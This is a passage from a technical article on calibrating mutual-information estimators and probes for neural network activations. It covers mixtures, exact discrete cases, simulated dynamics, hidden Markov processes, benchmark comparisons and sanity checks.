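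Their successor benchmark therefore also mixes systems, by drawing each pair at random from one of several components. Mixing can create or destroy information. For example, suppose two components are equally likely, and Y and Z are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 in the first, and between 1 and 2 in the second. Neither component holds any information, but the mixture holds 1 bit, because Z shows which component the pair came from. There is usually no formula for the information in a mixture, but the densities are known, so the researcher can estimate it by simulating many pairs and averaging their pointwise mutual information. The team used 200,000 pairs. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the pointwise value has a standard deviation of |ρ| nats, so the average would have a standard error of at most about 0.002 nats.

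The linear estimator found almost nothing in the mixtures below (all values in nats):

| System | Truth | CCA | MINE | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of +0.9 in half the pairs, −0.9 in the rest | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Five nested clouds, 5 coordinates | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Five nested clouds, 25 coordinates | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Twelve wavy bands | 1.31 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

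In the nested clouds, Y is close to a whole number from 1 to 5, and every coordinate of Z has mean 0 and standard deviation Y. One can estimate Y from the length of Z, but not from any weighted sum of its coordinates. A neural regression could do well here by learning to compute the squared length, unlike in the earlier code where Z determined the spread of Y. With 25 coordinates and 5,000 pairs, MINE still recovered only a little over half the information.

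A mixture can also simulate faulty data. The team took two pairs of variables with correlations of 0.8 and replaced a share of the Y values with unrelated noise that had a standard deviation of 5. With 5% replaced, the true information is at most 95% of the original 1.02 nats, or 0.97 nats. The nonlinear estimators tracked it well, but CCA was already unreliable. With unlimited data, CCA would give about 0.30 nats, because the outliers more than double the variance of Y. These outliers lower the linear estimate, whereas those in Foster and Grassberger's counterexample raised it because both variables took extreme values together.

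### Exact counts

When Y and Z each have finitely many values, the researcher can calculate the information by listing every combination with its probability and summing over them. The earlier exclusive-or example is the smallest case. For a discrete target and a continuous representation, it is often enough to count the target values that remain possible for each z.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) includes a system whose mutual information can be calculated exactly. Let Y be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let Z be Y plus noise drawn uniformly between 0 and a. If a is at most 1, the four ranges of Z do not overlap, so Z identifies Y and the mutual information is 2 bits. If a is 2, neighbouring ranges overlap, and three quarters of the time Z fits two values of Y equally well. This leaves 1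 bit of uncertainty in those cases, so the mutual information is 2 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 bits.

| Noise range a | Linear R² | Gaussian formula, bits | True information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 2.97 | 2.00 |

The Gaussian formula is too low in the first row and too high in the last. It is exactly right in the middle row, but only by coincidence. A researcher who tested only a = 1 would conclude that the formula works for this target, so a calibration needs several noise levels.

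### Simulated dynamics

Real signals often unfold over time, and the number of possible histories is too large to list. If the rules of the system are known, its information can still be computed by simulation. Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2026), in *ML-PWS*, do this for an input signal s and an output x:

1. Simulate an input from its known distribution, and an output in response.
2. Multiply the probabilities of each step of the output, given the input and the output so far. This gives p(x|s).
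3. Average p(x|s′) over many other simulated inputs s′. This gives p(x).
4. Average the logarithm of p(x|s)/p(x) over many simulated pairs.

Step 3 is the difficult one because nearly all other inputs make the observed output extremely unlikely, so the method mostly samples plausible inputs.

In one test system, each output was a saturating function of a Gaussian input, plus a fraction of the previous output and some noise. The estimators had 1,000 training trajectories of 30 steps. The linear Gaussian estimate stayed below the true information, as it must when the input is Gaussian, and fell further below as the function became more nonlinear. Three critics (MINE, InfoNCE and SMILE) also severely underestimated the information. These trajectories carry a lot of information, and the sample size limits how much of it critics can detect.

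The estimator that McAllester and Stratos tested, which subtracts two separately fitted cross-entropies, overestimated the information when the function was strongly nonlinear. In this system, each output step is Gaussian only when conditioned on the input. The network for the output alone therefore had a harder distribution to fit, and its error inflated the estimate of the output's entropy. Reinhardt and colleagues avoid this by fitting only the conditional distribution and computing the output's distribution from that fit and the known inputs, as in step 3. They prove that the error in the output's entropy then never exceeds the error in the conditional entropy, so the expected estimate is a lower bound.

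In another of their systems, the input changes only the variances and covariance of two outputs, whose means are always zero. The input and outputs are uncorrelated, so the linear estimate cannot be used. The neural critics also gave estimates near zero, while the new method reached the true value with about 1,000 training trajectories. Near-zero estimates from both a linear and a neural estimator are therefore weak evidence that there is no information.

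### Networks trained on hidden Markov processes

The systems so far replace the network's activations with artificial vectors. A researcher can instead train a real network on artificial data, such as tokens from a hidden Markov process. At each step, the process emits a visible token and its hidden state changes at random. An ideal observer who knows the process's probabilities can use Bayes' rule after every token to update its belief, which is the probability it assigns to each state.

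Suppose the state is 0 or 1, stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and emits a matching token 80% of the time. After one token of 1, an observer gives state 1 a probability of 0.80. By the next step this drops to 0.74, since the state may have switched. A second 1 raises it to 0.92, and a 0 lowers it to 0.42. Averaging the remaining uncertainty over all token sequences and subtracting it from the initial 1 bit gives the information the tokens hold about the current state: 0.28 bits after one token, 0.39 after two and 0.43 after three.

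If we train a transformer on such sequences, its activations at the third token depend only on the first three tokens, so they cannot hold more than the 0.43 bits those tokens carry about the state. A held-out probe estimate of 0.40 bits would place the true value between 0.40 and 0.43, apart from sampling error. Ordinary targets have no upper limit this tight.

Another option is to fit a linear map from the activations to the belief itself. This tests whether the network has computed what the ideal observer would compute, but a high R² is not enough to show that it has. After two tokens, the belief in this example is an exactly linear function of them. The first token moves it from 0.5 by 0.17 in either direction, and the second by 0.25. After three tokens, a linear fit to the tokens alone still has an R² of 0.98. An untrained network that kept its last three tokens in linearly readable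 form would therefore do about as well as a network that had learned to track the state.

The comparison needs at least two controls, the same architecture with random weights and a linear fit directly to the recent tokens. Training has contributed something only if the trained network beats both. The choice of process also matters. If a source repeatedly emits two fair random bits and then their exclusive-or, the ideal observer is certain of the third bit before it arrives, but a linear fit to the first two has an R² of zero. If a linear probe of the network predicts the third bit, some layer must have combined the first two nonlinearly. Random nonlinear layers can do part of this by accident, so the random-weight control is still necessary.

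The belief takes only a few distinct values, so its R² should not be converted into bits with the Gaussian formula. Bits about the belief also differ from bits about the state. After three tokens in the two-state example, the belief has an entropy of 2.86 bits, but the tokens hold only 0.43 bits about the state.

### No universal winner

No estimator is best on every kind of system. In the successor benchmark by Czyż and colleagues, CCA gave the closest estimate on 6 of the 26 systems. All 6 were Gaussian, or Gaussian with some of the pairs scrambled. On 14 others, its estimate was at most 0.04 nats.

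Foresti and colleagues compared three families of nonlinear estimator and concluded that there is "no universal winner". In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour estimators were more accurate than critics, especially when the true information was high, and took less computation. Critics worked better on high-dimensional inputs but could not estimate large values. Estimators based on diffusion models, which learn to generate the data, could estimate large values, but they needed the most samples and tended to overestimate when they had too few. All three families did worse when a trained reversible network had transformed a simple Gaussian system, although this transformation leaves the information unchanged. The comparison did not include a linear estimator.

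Some tests use pairs of real images that share a known amount of information. Both images are drawn independently from the same class. If each image is enough to identify the class, the mutual information between them is the entropy of the class, or 2.3 nats for ten equally common classes. Other tests use images that share brightness instead of class, so that the shared variable is continuous.

With a small change, this design also works for probes. The inputs are a network's activations on images, where the activations almost perfectly determine each image's class, and an artificial target is generated from the class. For example, the target can be the class label with probability 0.7 and otherwise one of the nine other labels, chosen at random. The target then shares $\log_2 10 - H_2(0.3) - 0.3\log_2 9$, or 1.49, bits of information with the class, and nearly the same amount with the activations.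 Only the target is artificial, so the estimator is still tested on real activations, with their uneven variances and correlations.

### Calibrating two probes

A calibration should resemble the real study as closely as possible in everything except that the answer is known. For a continuous target, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Draw n Gaussian vectors with d coordinates, using the same n, d and covariance matrix as the real activations.
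2. Choose three independent weighted sums of the coordinates, A, B and C, each scaled to variance 1. Let B′ be B if C is positive and −B if C is negative. B′ is a standard Gaussian, but no linear probe can predict any of it.
3. Set $g = \sqrt{s}\,A + \sqrt{1-s}\,B'$, where s is the linear share, between 0 and 1. Then g is a standard Gaussian whatever s is.
4. Let Y be g plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The mutual information is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+1/\sigma^2)$, or 1 bit for a variance of 1/3. Choose several noise levels that cover the range of the real estimates.
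5. If the real target is continuous, replace the values of Y with real target values in the same order. This gives Y the real distribution without changing the information.
6. Run both probes exactly as on the real data, including the penalty search, early stopping and any choice of layer.
7. Shuffle Y and run them again, for a case with no information.
8. Repeat for several values of s, for a quarter, a half and all of the examples, and with at least ten random seeds, each with new data and new initial weights.
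9. Plot the estimate minus the truth for both probes, keeping the sign.

Before step 5, the best possible linear estimate at 1 bit of true information is:

| Linear share s | Linear estimate with unlimited data, bits | Signed error, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | −0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

With 1,000 coordinates and 5,000 examples, least squares would lose about another 0.16 bits in the first row. An MLP could in principle reach 1 bit in every row, so its shortfall measures how much it fails to learn from this amount of data. Both probes can perform poorly on low-variance directions, so it is worth placing A, B and C in high-variance directions in some runs and low-variance directions in others.

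The signs of the errors help to identify the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| MLP above ridge, both below the truth | The code is curved, and the MLP has learned part of it | Add data and see whether the MLP keeps rising |
| Ridge above MLP, both below the truth | The MLP has too few examples | Add data or shrink the network |
| Ridge above the truth, but near zero on shuffled targets | The Gaussian formula omits J(Y) | Transform the target or subtract J(Y) |
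| Either probe clearly above zero on shuffled targets | Scoring on training data, selection on the test set or an overstated H(Y) | Check the data split and the entropy |
| Both below the truth and level as n grows | Neither probe can represent or learn the code | Try another family of probes |

Suppose that in the real study the ridge estimate was 0.6 bits and the MLP estimate was 0.5. If the MLP estimate is 0.9 bits in a calibration with the same n and d, where the true information is 1 bit and the linear share is 0.5, then the real representations are unlikely to hold 1 bit in a code of that kind, because the MLP estimate would have been higher. If the calibration estimate is only 0.3 bits, the real result is weak evidence about nonlinear information.

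The calibration covers only codes like those it tested. An MLP that learns to flip the sign of one weighted sum might still fail on an exclusive-or of ten. A researcher also cannot work backwards from an estimate to the true information, because a linear estimate of 0.13 bits could come from a weak linear code that holds 0.13 bits or from the spiral with a speed of 0.5, which holds 0.74. Multiplying a real estimate by a correction factor from the calibration would also be a mistake, because the factor can vary even within one system. In the protein-model audit, the critics recovered a smaller share of a weak signal than of a strong one.

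### Checks on data with no known answer

Three tests of an estimator don't require knowing the true mutual information. The estimate should be close to zero for shuffled pairs, should not rise as noise is added to Z, and should double when two independent examples are joined into one. An estimator that fails any of these tests is unreliable, but passing them proves little, since a linear estimate passes all three on the exclusive-or code.

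Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that reliable estimates are possible even for high-dimensional data with few samples, provided that a small number of underlying variables account for the dependence. They propose several checks for neural critics, one of which compares the critic's estimate with a linear estimate from CCA. If the CCA estimate is higher, the critic is missing structure in the data. The benchmark results above show that this comparison is fair only if both are scored on data not used to fit them.

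Another check is to vary the number of dimensions an estimator uses. In one experiment, the team copied ten pairs of correlated variables until each vector had 500 coordinates. CCA gave the correct value once it could use ten pairs of directions, and using more made no difference. When they instead passed the same variables through fixed random networks, again with 500 outputs, the CCA estimate kept rising as they allowed more directions. An estimate that keeps rising like this should not be trusted, though one that levels off may still be too low.

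Their third check concerns when to stop training. They trained critics on 256 or 16,384 pairs from a system like this with a true value of 4 bits. The estimate on the training pairs rose past 4 bits without any visible change in the curve, so the curve didn't show when to stop. The estimate on held-out pairs rose, then collapsed as the critic overfitted. They recommend stopping at the peak of the held-out curve.

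They then report the training estimate from that step, reasoning that the peak identifies the critic that generalises best. This estimate may be closer to the truth, but it is computed on the pairs the critic was trained on, so it may be too high. The held-out peak is also slightly too high, for the same reason as the best of several layers. A researcher who needs a lower bound can use the peak only to choose the stopping point, and then score the critic from that step on a third set of pairs.
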